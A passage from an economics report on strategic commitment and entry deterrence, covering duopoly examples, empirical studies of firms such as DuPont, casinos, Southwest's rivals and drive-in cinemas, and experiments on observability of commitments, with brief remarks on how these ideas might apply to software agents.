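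A calculation for this report shows that whether a firm should reveal a cost cut depends on the market. In the quantity market, suppose one firm can cut its unit cost from 6 to 5. If the rival doesn't know about the cut and keeps producing 8 units, the firm gains 8.25. If the rival sees the cut, it produces less and the firm gains 11.1. In the price market, suppose both firms have a unit cost of 1 and one can cut its cost to zero. That firm gains 10.5 if the cut is secret but only 9.8 if it is visible, because the rival lowers its price in response. If the technology for the cut cost 10, the firm in the quantity market should buy it only if the rival will see the cut, and the firm in the price market should buy it only if it can keep the cut secret.

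An incumbent in the price market therefore needs to look tough to deter a newcomer, but would rather look soft if the newcomer enters anyway. This is a problem when it isn't sure it can prevent entry. Ellison gives an example from Michael Whinston's work, in which a phone monopolist also sells headphones. If the firm sells the two only as a bundle, it earns its phone profit only when it also sells headphones, so it competes as if its headphones were cheaper to make. That may keep a rival headphone maker out, but if the rival enters anyway, the firm has committed itself to a harsher price war.

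### What an early commitment gives up

The comparison so far assumes that the leader knows everything it needs to. In practice, an agent that commits early may not yet know how large the market is, what its rival wants or whether its own plan will work, and by committing it gives up the chance to adapt when it finds out.

An example computed for this text shows how large this loss can be in the quantity market. The price is either 30 + *t* or 30 − *t* minus total output, with equal probability. The leader chooses its output before it knows whether demand is high or low, and the follower chooses after learning both demand and the leader's output. The leader still does best to produce 12 and expects to earn 72. The follower now expects 36 + *t*²/4, because it can produce more when demand is high and less when it is low. If both firms wait to learn demand and then choose simultaneously, each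 expects 64 + *t*²/9.

When *t* is zero, a firm earns 8 more by leading than by waiting. This advantage disappears when *t* reaches about 8.5. At *t* = 9, a leader would earn 126 in a strong market and 18 in a weak one, an average of 72, while two firms that had both waited would each earn 121 in a strong market and 25 in a weak one, an average of 73. At *t* = 12, even the follower expects to earn as much as the leader.

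In the price market, waiting becomes as good as leading with much less uncertainty, when the 16 in the demand formula could be about 1.1 higher or lower. The leader gains only 0.25 by leading, so almost anything it could learn by waiting is worth more.

Uncertainty also raises the capacity an incumbent needs to keep a newcomer out, which can make deterrence less profitable than accepting entry. In Maskin's earlier example, where the newcomer's smallest possible plant is 0.2, an incumbent facing certain demand earns 0.16 by deterring entry and 0.125 by accepting it. If we extend the example so that demand shifts by two-thirds in either direction, the capacity needed for deterrence rises from 0.8 to about 1.03, and the expected profit from deterrence falls to about 0.03. Accepting entry still earns 0.125, because the incumbent then builds a capacity of only 0.5 and uses all of it even when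 demand is weak.

Maskin adds that deterrence is even harder if the newcomer can choose its capacity after demand becomes known. The newcomer could keep its original plan and earn the same on average as before, and it would change the plan only if demand made another capacity more profitable.

Moving second can also be better when nothing is uncertain. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, the incumbent moves first, but the newcomer makes the last large investment before the two firms compete and can drive the incumbent out by building a very large plant. Ramey finds that the higher the fixed costs a firm can avoid by closing, the more the incumbent has to restrict its own capacity to prevent this, and the greater the newcomer's relative advantage.

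### A test for other interactions

An agent considering a commitment can start by asking what the other side would do if it were certain the agent would be more aggressive. In Chicken, the other driver would swerve, and in Schelling's house sale, the seller would accept the buyer's price. If the two sides were competing shops, the rival would probably cut its prices too, starting a price war. The other side's payoffs help predict its response, but its past conduct matters too, since followers in Huck and colleagues' experiments yielded less than they would have if they had only been maximizing their payoffs.

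The agent can then ask how much it would learn by waiting, and whether it could still use what it learned. In the quantity market, this means comparing the 8 it gains by leading with the *t*²/9 it gains by knowing demand. If demand will stay uncertain until after both firms have had to choose, the agent learns nothing by waiting, and only the 8 matters. Likewise, if a third party's offer expires tonight and two bidders won't know what the goods are worth until next week, neither bidder can learn their value in time by waiting.

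The pressure to commit early is greatest when the other side would yield and an agent would learn little by waiting. Under these conditions, two agents can easily both commit at once, so knowing whether the other side has already committed is very valuable. In the quantity market, this knowledge is worth 36 to a firm that is about to commit to 12 units when its rival has already done so.

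## What firms have done when entry threatened

An incumbent that has deterred a newcomer is hard to tell apart from one that nobody wanted to challenge, because in both cases an economist who studies the market later finds an established firm and no rival. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* that this problem arises because firms respond to a threat that researchers cannot observe.

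Firms hold unused capacity for many reasons, so it isn't clear evidence that they are trying to deter entry. *Entry Deterring Capacity in the Texas Lodging Industry* (Conlin and Kadiyali, 2004) lists several. A firm may expect demand to grow, or may have built its plant when demand was higher. Demand may also vary by season. Capacity tends to come in large units, so a firm that needs a little more must often build much more. *Chronic Excess Capacity in U.S. Industry* concluded that most American industries hold far more capital than they need to produce their output at the lowest cost, perhaps because plants have a minimum efficient size.

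A firm with no idle capacity may still be deterring entry. In Dixit's model, the incumbent deters entry while using everything it has built, so a researcher who looks only for idle plant would miss this deterrence. Better tests need a circumstance in which a firm trying to deter entry would behave differently from one only preparing for growth.

### Chemical plants

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical products. As Conlin and Kadiyali describe the method, Lieberman related the building of new plants by incumbents and entrants to the industry's growth, number of plants and average plant size. An incumbent trying to deter entry should build sooner than an entrant would under the same conditions. Lieberman found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry and generally invested much as entrants did.

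Lieberman's companion study of 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), found that incumbents in concentrated industries, where a few firms have most of the market, invested faster after a newcomer entered. When another incumbent expanded, these incumbents cut back to make room for it. Incumbents in less concentrated industries did not respond differently to newcomers and other incumbents. The concentrated industries had a lot of excess capacity after entry, but Lieberman found little sign that incumbents had built it beforehand as a deterrent. The evidence suggested that they were trying to stop newcomers from growing rather than from entering.

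These incumbents fought entry without having committed to it beforehand. A newcomer that knew how they usually behaved would still have had reason to expect a fight, so the pattern may have discouraged some entry. But if fighting was in the incumbents' interest anyway, they needed no commitment, and the pattern would have been what Schelling calls a warning.

*Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries* found that, across 24 chemical products, an investment by one firm temporarily made its rivals less likely to expand. Large firms tended to keep their market shares, while smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. Building first mainly reduced the risk that a rival would build the same capacity at the same time. It didn't bring a lasting increase in market share, and followers lost little by waiting their turn to build.

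DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment, looks more like the contests in the theory. The standard case study is Ghemawat's *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (1984). According to Conlin and Kadiyali, its main conclusion is that DuPont, the lowest-cost producer, pre-empted its competitors' expansion by adding capacity in the 1970s. Robles adds that DuPont built a plant at DeLisle, Mississippi, while acknowledging that the plant might have to stand ready until the market improved.

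DuPont's low costs would have made its threat to run a large plant more credible. In *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, Rosenbaum calculated from the industry's market and cost data that a firm with this cost advantage could have expanded enough to set a price at which its rivals would not expand. The calculation shows that the strategy was feasible but does not establish that DuPont followed it.

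Economists disagree about how to classify the DuPont case. Conlin and Kadiyali present it as pre-emption, whereas Robles lists Ghemawat's study among those that did not find firms using idle capacity to prevent entry. The two readings are compatible because DuPont was competing with existing producers that wanted to grow, and it expected to need the plant eventually. Lieberman's result is also an average over 38 products, so it doesn't rule out occasional cases like DuPont's.

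### Titanium, hotels and casinos

Some later studies found more evidence of deterrence. Mathis and Koscianski's *Excess capacity as a barrier to entry in the US titanium industry* (1997) examined titanium metal, a different product from DuPont's pigment, and concluded that idle capacity reduced entry between 1962 and 1991. Conlin and Kadiyali object that the data in such studies were too limited to rule out other explanations for the relationship.

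Idle capacity could also discourage newcomers even if nobody built it for that purpose. Conlin and Kadiyali describe Masson and Shaanan's study of 26 American industries, which found less entry where idle capacity was high. But more concentrated industries did not hold significantly more of it, and Masson and Shaanan concluded that they had no evidence that firms added capacity strategically. The incumbent's reason for building the capacity may make no difference to a newcomer, who cares whether the incumbent will use it.

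Conlin and Kadiyali tried to isolate the deterrence motive by asking which firms would gain most from keeping newcomers out. When several firms share a market, they all benefit if a newcomer stays away, so each would like the others to pay for the spare capacity. A firm with most of the market keeps most of the benefit and has more reason to pay. If firms hold idle capacity to deter entry, it should therefore be higher in concentrated markets and, within a market, at larger firms.

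A study of 3,830 hotels and other lodging properties in Texas from 1991 to 1997 compared idle capacity, counted as unoccupied rooms, with market concentration. It measured concentration by summing the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. When each county was treated as a market, a rise of 1,000 points went with slightly less than half a percentage point more idle capacity. This is a small effect, since about 42% of rooms were empty on average.

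The comparison between firms is more convincing because firms in the same market and year face much the same demand. After adjusting for hotel brand and recent openings, a firm whose share of county capacity was ten percentage points larger had a vacancy rate 1.15 percentage points higher. The result depends on those adjustments. In the raw county averages, firms with above-average shares had lower vacancy rates, partly because independent hotels were smaller and emptier than branded ones. Conlin and Kadiyali think deterrence is the more likely explanation but could not rule out others, such as large firms expecting faster growth.

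They also found that most new hotels belonged to owners with no other property in the county, so any deterrence was far from complete. Wilson (2010), in *Branding and Spatial Preemption*, studied branded hotels in Texas and found that large lodging companies do not deter competitors from entering. Wilson attributed this to travellers' strong preferences for particular brands. If some travellers prefer a rival's brand, an incumbent can't win them all by opening more of its own hotels.

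Casinos provide better evidence because their would-be competitors leave records. In *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, Cookson used data on plans to open American casinos, including plans that never went ahead, and so captured some potential competitors that a list of operating firms would miss. Existing casinos expanded when a planned casino nearby might not open, but did not respond when it was certain to open.

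That difference is hard to explain by growth forecasts alone, since a promising market should encourage expansion in both cases. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the entry plan would fail. Some of those plans may have been weak already, so the figure may overstate the expansions' effect. Cookson concluded that investing in deterrence can work, especially when newcomers also face other serious obstacles.

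### Fares on routes that Southwest might enter

Airlines can respond to a threat much faster than casinos can, by changing their prices. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005) found a way to identify when the threat began. Southwest Airlines, a fast-growing competitor, often started service at an airport without immediately connecting it to every other airport it served. In October 2006, for example, it began flying from Washington Dulles and already served Cleveland, but did not yet fly between the two. Other airlines on that route could see that Southwest might soon join them.

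In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, Southwest had an 18.5% chance per quarter of entering a route once it served the airports at both ends, about 70 times the chance when it served only one. Goolsbee and Syverson followed seven major airlines' fares on 704 such routes between 1993 and 2004 and compared them with the same airlines' fares there two to three years before Southwest began serving the second airport.

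| Stage | Change in incumbents' fares |
|---|---|
| Southwest starts at the second airport but does not fly the route | −17% |
| Southwest has still not entered three or more quarters later | −24% |
| Southwest starts flying the route | −21% |
| Southwest has been flying the route for some time | −29% |

*Each figure compares fares with the earlier baseline, so the reductions do not add up.*

More than half of the eventual fare reduction therefore came before Southwest flew the route. Fares seem to have started falling about three quarters before Southwest began serving the second airport, which makes sense because the airline usually announced its arrival months ahead. The 24% figure may partly reflect selection, since Southwest may have waited longest to enter the routes where incumbents had cut fares most.

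Lower costs at the airports don't explain much of the reduction. When Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for the same airlines' fares from those airports to other destinations, the initial reduction was still 15%. Fares also didn't fall at neighbouring airports that served the same city but faced no threat of entry from Southwest.

The airlines did not clearly add seats or flights, and their existing planes became fuller. This is evidence that they did not use spare capacity as a deterrent, at least on these routes. An aircraft is a weak commitment to one route anyway, because the airline can move it to another. Conlin and Kadiyali chose to study hotels partly because a hotel can't move.

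To test whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out, Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 other routes, much as Cookson later did with casinos. On these routes, Southwest began flying as soon as it reached the second airport, as it had announced it would. Deterrence was practically impossible there, and incumbents did not cut fares significantly before entry. But the data were too imprecise to show that incumbents behaved differently on these routes than on the others, so Goolsbee and Syverson called the evidence on motive mixed. If incumbents were trying to deter Southwest, they often failed, since it had entered 533 of the 704 routes by the end of 2004.

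*Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) extends this approach to all routes threatened by Southwest from 1999 to 2022. One of its examples is the route between Denver and John Wayne Airport in California. Southwest served both airports from early 2006 but did not fly between them until late 2008. Fares at United and Frontier, the two airlines already on the route, fell during that period and again after Southwest entered. United's fares had not obviously changed when it competed directly with Frontier for a couple of years before that, so the threat from Southwest seems to have affected them more than competition from Frontier had.

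### Why cut a fare that can go up tomorrow?

A low fare, like the limit price described earlier, does not commit the airline to anything, so it would have to influence Southwest's decision in some other way. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest it works through customer loyalty. Passengers who fly with an airline while its fares are low may join its frequent-flyer programme or get used to the airline, and so be less likely to switch later. In an earlier draft, Goolsbee and Syverson found smaller fare cuts on holiday routes than on routes with more business travellers, who use loyalty programmes most. Customer loyalty outlasts a low fare, so an airline that wins it has changed the market the newcomer will face, much as building a plant would.

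Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A model of dynamic limit pricing*, explain the cuts by building on Milgrom and Roberts's idea that a low price can be evidence of low costs. In the 2020 model, the incumbent sends this signal repeatedly while the newcomer is deciding whether to enter. They found that this repetition contributes to large price changes. When they calibrated the model to the airline industry, it predicted a pattern of fare cuts across routes similar to the real one.

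The earlier example of limit pricing helps show why a longer horizon can deepen price cuts. In that example, a high-cost incumbent would not copy a low-cost incumbent's price of 9, because it would give up 81 to gain 80. Suppose that staying alone in the market would now be worth 80 in each of two later periods, and that a newcomer would have to pay its fixed cost in both. The high-cost incumbent would then gain 160 by copying, so a price of 9 would no longer deter it. To do that, the low-cost incumbent would have to charge about 5.30, below the other's unit cost of 6. It would still be willing to, because it would give up about 125 to protect about 165. This calculation was made for this text and leaves out the further signalling in Sweeting and colleagues' model.

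Both explanations fit large fare cuts before entry, but they have different implications for commitment. If the cuts work by building loyalty, which takes time, an airline has some reason to act before its rival does. If they work by conveying information, better information would remove the need to cut fares.

### Market size as a test of motive

Ellison and Ellison (2011), in *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents*, proposed a test that doesn't require researchers to know when entry was threatened or to find failed entry plans. They compared markets of different sizes. Nobody will enter a very small market even if the incumbent does nothing, and newcomers will enter a very large one whatever it does. The incumbent can change the outcome only in medium-sized markets, so any behaviour intended to deter entry should be most visible there.

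A firm that advertises only to sell more will tend to advertise more in a larger market, and growth forecasts also give firms a reason to build more there. A peak or dip in medium-sized markets therefore suggests that something besides these ordinary motives is affecting firms' decisions. Economists call this pattern non-monotonic because it changes direction as the market grows. The test assumes that medium-sized markets aren't unusual in some other relevant way.

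Ellison and Ellison studied drugs that lost patent protection between 1986 and 1992. Drug makers know roughly when their patents will expire and can expect generic competition after that. The data covered advertising, prices and the number of versions of each drug the incumbent sold. Incumbents in medium-sized markets advertised less than those in small or large markets, and were more likely to cut advertising just before the patent expired.

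A drug maker can deter a generic competitor by advertising less, because the generic maker sells the same drug and can benefit from demand that the advertising created. Such advertising is the soft kind of investment described earlier, which a firm should cut back to keep newcomers out. Researchers who looked only for extra spending would have missed this strategy.

Gil and colleagues used the same idea to study drive-in cinema firms that hurried to enter empty markets. Drive-ins spread rapidly across the United States after the Second World War, while equipment improved and became cheaper. A firm that opened early paid more but might keep a rival out.

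An example computed for this report shows why market size matters. Suppose two firms are each considering opening a cinema in the same county. Before opening costs, a single cinema would earn 144, and two would earn 64 each. Opening costs 100 now or 80 later, and opening now brings no extra earnings in the meantime. A firm with no potential rival would wait and make a profit of 64. A firm facing a rival may prefer to open now and make 44, because the rival will then stay away. If both open now, each loses 36.

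Opening early makes sense only if the county is neither too small nor too large. In a county half the size, even a single cinema would earn only 72, so neither firm would open. In a county one and a half times the size, two cinemas would earn 96 each, so both firms would eventually open whatever the other did, and opening early would only add 20 to a firm's costs.

Gil and colleagues measured market size by the share of days with a maximum temperature between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius, since drive-in cinemas often had to close in bad weather. They preferred this to population because population can also affect costs such as wages. Among the 1,996 counties that got at least one drive-in between 1945 and 1957, the probability that one opened before 1950 rose with the share of warm days up to about 47%, then fell. The eventual number of drive-ins rose with the share of warm days without a peak,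 which suggests that the share was a reasonable measure of market size.

The evidence for the peak is moderately strong. When the researchers divided counties into fifths by warmth, early entry was most likely in the second-warmest fifth, and the drop in the warmest fifth was barely statistically significant. They found a similar pattern in the number of years before the first cinema opened, but it was not significant under Ellison and Ellison's test.

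Gil and colleagues estimated the cost of hurrying by fitting a model of entry to 2,713 counties and comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. In the alternative, each firm fixes in advance its probability of opening in each period and cannot adjust it to the number of cinemas already in the county. Opening early therefore can't deter rivals, so firms have no reason to hurry.

The comparison suggests that the wish to pre-empt rivals increased early entry by as much as 50% in medium-sized markets without changing how many cinemas there eventually were. This wish also raised total entry costs in those markets by about 5% and lowered firms' expected value by about 1%. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because the model predicts nearly six times as many cinemas by the end of 1947 as actually existed.

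In the alternative, which Gil and colleagues call "commitment", every firm binds itself to a timetable that does not depend on what the others do. This makes the firms slightly better off because it removes the advantage of going first. This kind of commitment is the reverse of a leader's, which benefits the leader because the follower can still respond.

### What would differ for software agents

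A chemical company that builds a plant before a newcomer arrives commits a lot of money based on a forecast, whereas one that waits can still expand afterward. This may be why Lieberman found that chemical companies rarely built ahead of entry. A software agent might adopt a binding rule in seconds at almost no cost, so it would have less reason to wait. Lieberman's finding is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would rarely commit early.

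However, a plant is convincing partly because it is expensive. If an agent's owner can replace a rule as easily as the agent adopted it, the rule is more like an airline fare than a plant, though rivals might still learn something from it about the agent's costs or intentions.

The effect of market size should carry over to agents better, because it depends on payoffs rather than on how firms build things. An agent gains nothing by trying to deter a rival that will certainly compete or one that never would. If agents behave like the casinos and drive-in operators, the pressure to commit early should be greatest when the rival is close to undecided. Researchers could test this more directly with agents than with firms. Gil and colleagues had to build a model to estimate what cinema owners would have done without the motive to pre-empt, but an experimenter can run the same agent again with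 the rival removed.

The modest losses in these studies are a poor guide to how much harm an AI agent's mistake could do. DuPont could hold its new plant until demand grew, airlines could raise their fares again, and a cinema owner who opened too soon still had the cinema. An agent bound to carry out a damaging threat might have nothing comparable to recover.

Speed also matters when two sides want to avoid committing at the same time. In the chemical industry, one firm's investment temporarily made its rivals less likely to build, which helped firms avoid duplicating each other's capacity. A plant takes long enough to build that a competitor can notice it and postpone its own. Two agents that bind themselves within the same second would have no time to react to each other.

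## What a rival must see for a commitment to work

Rivals can usually see a chemical plant being built, but when a firm binds itself with a contract or a production plan, they may have only a second-hand report, which may be wrong. Models of commitment usually assume that one side moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and found that even a slight chance of error in observing the move eliminates the leader's advantage.

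### A report that is almost always right

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example. The leader produces either a large or a moderate amount. The follower either yields by producing little or holds firm.

| | Follower yields | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a large amount | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

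*The leader's payoff comes first.*

The leader earns 1 more from moderate output than from large output, whatever the follower does. If the two choose simultaneously, the leader therefore produces a moderate amount, the follower holds firm, and each earns 4. If the follower can see the leader's move, it yields to large output and holds firm against moderate output. The leader then earns 5 from large output and 4 from moderate output, so it produces a large amount.

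Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell looked for pure equilibria, in which neither side randomises and neither could gain by changing its plan alone. In none of them does the leader produce a large amount. If it planned to, the follower would expect large output before any report arrived, so it would put a report of moderate output down to the 1% chance of error and yield anyway. But if the follower yields whatever the report, the leader can switch to moderate output and earn 6 instead of 5.

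If the follower expects moderate output, it dismisses a report of "large" in the same way and keeps its own output unchanged. The leader would earn only 3 from large output, so it stays at moderate output and earns 4, as if nobody had moved first. The same reasoning applies even if the report is right 99.99% of the time. The reasoning fails only when the report is perfect, because the follower can then no longer dismiss an unexpected report as an error.

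Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, in which at least one side randomises. When errors are rare, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. With a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium produces a large amount 99% of the time. A report of "moderate" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing to yield to about half of such reports. This makes the leader indifferent between its two outputs, and it earns about 4.99.

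This equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time, and even at 75% the leader earns 4.5. In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader rarely produces a large amount and earns about 4.01. An indifferent leader has no reason to randomise at exactly the required rate, so it isn't obvious why players would end up in the better equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens answer that players would reach it under one theory of how they choose among equilibria.

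### Doubt about the leader

In Bagwell's argument, the follower is so sure what the leader will do that it learns nothing by watching. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that this is unrealistic because a real follower has at least some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so it has a reason to watch.

A calculation for this text shows that a small amount of doubt about the leader is enough to make commitment work in Bagwell's game. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader can produce only a moderate amount and a 2% chance that it always produces a large amount. The report of the leader's output is still wrong 1% of the time. Even if every other leader produces a large amount, a report of "moderate" is about twice as likely to be true as false, so the follower believes it.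 It also believes a report of "large". An ordinary leader then earns 4.98 on average from large output and 4.02 from moderate output, so it chooses large output without randomising. The result holds as long as the follower gives each of the two possibilities a higher probability than the report's error rate.

Whether reports are false or merely missing also matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer study a follower that sees the leader's move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. With their payoffs, the leader can commit in a pure-strategy equilibrium if the follower has at least a three-quarters chance of seeing the move.

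With Bagwell's payoffs, commitment works if the follower has at least a one-half chance of seeing the leader's move, because a leader that secretly switches from large to moderate output gains 1 if the follower sees nothing and loses 1 if the follower sees the switch. In theory, then, a 1% chance of a false report can do more damage than a 40% chance of no report, because a follower that knows its information is accurate has no reason to ignore it.

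### Experiments with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim at Humboldt University with a similar two-by-two game. In the main sessions, 120 economics students played five rounds each, never meeting the same opponent twice. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope.

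| Chance of a false report | Leaders producing a large amount, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

*The ten-round session used 22 additional students.*

Bagwell's prediction was reasonably accurate in the first round when the error rate was 10%, but it failed once people had some experience. Followers who received a report of "large" held firm in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that followers believed the reports, and they exploited that trust. Oddly, leaders committed more consistently with a 1% error rate than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the error-free version began to vary their choices out of boredom.

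Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. But their data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people treated the report as the truth. With a 1% error rate, followers in the mixed equilibrium should yield to about half of all "moderate" reports. In the experiment they yielded to only 4 of 18, although this is a small sample.

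Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, tested missing reports instead of false ones. Their followers either saw the leader's output exactly or saw nothing. In the quantity market used earlier, where a leader produces 12 units if seen and 8 if unseen, a leader with a chance *p* of being seen should produce

24/(3 − *p*).

This gives 9.6 units if the follower sees the leader's output half the time. In the experiment, the leaders' advantage was smaller than the theory predicts and rose only weakly with the chance that followers would see their output.

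Followers who could not see the leader's output tried to predict it and responded optimally. Those who saw it tended to produce slightly more than their best response, which Güth, Müller and Spiegel interpret as punishment for leaders who tried to exploit their position. Being visible therefore also exposed leaders to retaliation, which made them less aggressive.

The two experiments' results differ partly because of their payoffs. Huck and Müller chose payoffs that never gave both players the same amount, so followers had no equal split to defend. Hildenbrand notes that Güth, Müller and Spiegel used a 20-by-20 version of the standard quantity market, where simultaneous choice gives equal profits. The evidence that commitment survives false reports therefore comes from a simple game that gave followers little reason for resentment.

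### When looking costs something

A follower may also have to spend money or time to learn what the leader did, perhaps by hiring an investigator or working through a contract. *The Fragility of Commitment*, by John Morgan and Felix Várdy (2013), shows that having to spend even a little can remove the advantage of moving first. The paper covers standard markets where firms choose quantities, price competition between differentiated products, and indirect commitments such as investments that change how a firm will compete later. In these games, the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not see the leader's action.

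In the quantity market, one output gives the leader the highest profit for any given chance that the follower will look, so the leader has no reason to randomise. The follower can work out that output without paying to look. But if the follower doesn't look, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously, and each produces 8.

Bagwell's two-by-two game is an exception because the leader can be indifferent between its two outputs. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. In one mixed equilibrium, the leader produces a large amount 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields without looking. The leader then earns 5, its full payoff from committing. In other equilibria it earns only 4, so a small penalty for looking makes the leader's advantage uncertain but doesn't necessarily remove it.

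Looking is also worthwhile if the follower cannot fully predict what it will see. A follower in the quantity market that thinks the leader is equally likely to produce 11 or 13 units would gain 0.25 on average by finding out which. Morgan and Várdy (2013) find that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

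Whether a commitment works also depends on what information the follower can buy. In one setting in Morgan and Várdy (2005), *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, the follower can buy information about the leader's effort but not about how effective that effort was. A follower that can already predict the effort gains nothing by paying. If effectiveness depends partly on luck, the follower would learn something new from a report on effectiveness.

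### Secret instructions

An owner can try to commit by giving a hired manager binding instructions. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), the economist Michael Katz examined whether this works when rivals cannot see the contract. In the quantity market, an order to produce 12 units earns the owner the leader's profit if the rival can read it. A secret order still binds the manager but cannot influence the rival, who has to work out which order the owner would want to give. An owner that expected the rival to produce 6 would secretly order 9, and the rival would then want to produce 7.5. Continuing this reasoning leads back to 8 units each.

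A secret threat is less clear-cut because whoever makes it loses nothing as long as it works. In the earlier example, an incumbent binds itself to flood the market if a newcomer enters. If the newcomer cannot see the contract but believes it exists, it stays out, and the incumbent loses nothing by having signed, so the newcomer's belief may be correct. But the newcomer may also believe there is no contract and enter, and an incumbent that expected this would not have wanted to sign. If signing carries even a small fee, the outcome in which the incumbent signs and the newcomer stays out becomes hard to sustain. An incumbent sure that the newcomer would stay out could save the fee without the newcomer noticing, and the newcomer could anticipate this.

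### Committing not to look

A follower can benefit from being unable to observe the leader's output, as long as the leader knows this. In the quantity market, the follower then earns 64 rather than 36, because the leader can no longer influence it and goes back to producing 8.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people use this tactic. Their experiment at the University of Copenhagen had 254 participants across four versions of a bargaining game. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100. The first player chose a demand before the second did. In the main version, the second player began by deciding whether to see that demand, and the first player knew about the decision.

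A second player who looks at the first player's demand can be pushed into accepting almost nothing, since the only alternative is zero. If the second player refuses to look, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously, and an equal split is the obvious solution. Refusing is therefore better, but only if the first player knows about it. Otherwise the refusal can't influence the demand, and the second player does better by looking.

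At the start of the main version, fewer than 40% of second players refused to look, but towards the end of the 15 rounds more than 85% refused. When the first player could not see the decision, most second players correctly chose to look from the first round. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, attributes the slower learning in the main version to a belief that information is always good. Participants had to unlearn this belief, which serves people well in most everyday decisions. They did so partly through experience, as players who had earned more by refusing were more likely to refuse again.

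| Second player's choice | First player's average demand | Second player's average demand | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, and the first player knew | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Looked, and the first player knew | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Refused, but the first player didn't know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Looked, but the first player didn't know | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

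Players chose whether to look, so those who refused may have differed in other ways from those who looked. A separate version in which everyone had to look gives a fairer comparison. In that version, second players earned 34.6 points and first players 48.9, so a visible refusal seems to have raised the second player's earnings by about 12 points and lowered the first player's by only about 3. It also prevented many breakdowns, because second players who saw a greedy demand often preferred to leave both sides with nothing.

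Secret refusals were by far the worst choice. First players still demanded about 60 points, while the second players who had refused to look demanded about 49. Many of these demands were incompatible, and average earnings roughly halved. Visible refusals also worked in large part because there was an obvious equal split. Players with unequal claims, or different ideas of fairness, could easily fail to agree without seeing each other's demands.

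### Readable code and agents that won't read it

Software agents could make their commitments easier to observe than firms can. If an agent publishes its code with a digital signature, another agent can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it. A rival may still fail to get the code, but it won't mistake an altered copy for the original. If the published code is the code that runs, signing it should restore much of the first mover's advantage, even if some rivals never read it.

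Even if reading another agent's code becomes easy, it will still take some time and computing power. That should matter little between unfamiliar agents, which have plenty to learn from each other's code. It may matter more between two copies of the same model. If each copy can predict what the other will do, neither has much reason to check the other's code, and a commitment can't influence a copy that doesn't check for it.

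An agent can also cancel a rival's advantage by refusing to read the rival's code, but whether it should depends on the market. In the earlier price market, where the follower does better than the leader, refusing would lower the follower's profit from 58.9 to 56.9 and leave the leader slightly worse off too. In the quantity market, refusing is very profitable if the agent does it before the leader commits. If the leader has already committed to 12 units and the other agent produces 8 without looking, the leader earns 48 instead of 72. The agent that refused earns 32, only 4 less than if it had yielded, but in Chicken refusing too late would cause a crash.

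An agent's promise not to read its rival's commitment is hard to believe, because the agent would gain by secretly reading it once the rival had moved. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, more than 80% of second players looked at the first player's move when the first player could not tell whether they had. To make its refusal credible, an agent might have to publish code showing that it cannot read the rival's commitment. The rival would then have to read that code before binding itself.

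## Who commits early when both sides can

In the cases so far, the firms didn't choose who moved first, because one was already in the market or an experimenter assigned the roles. If both firms in the quantity market can choose when to move, both want to lead, because the leader earns 72 and the follower 36. *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1990) makes timing part of the game and compares two sets of rules. Hurrying does harm only under the second set.

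### When firms announce only a time

Under the first set of rules, each firm announces whether it will produce early or late. Both firms learn the announcements, then choose their outputs in the announced order. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) applies these rules to the quantity market.

| | Rival moves early | Rival moves late |
|---|---|---|
| Firm moves early | 64, 64 | 72, 36 |
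| Firm moves late | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

*The firm's profit comes first.*

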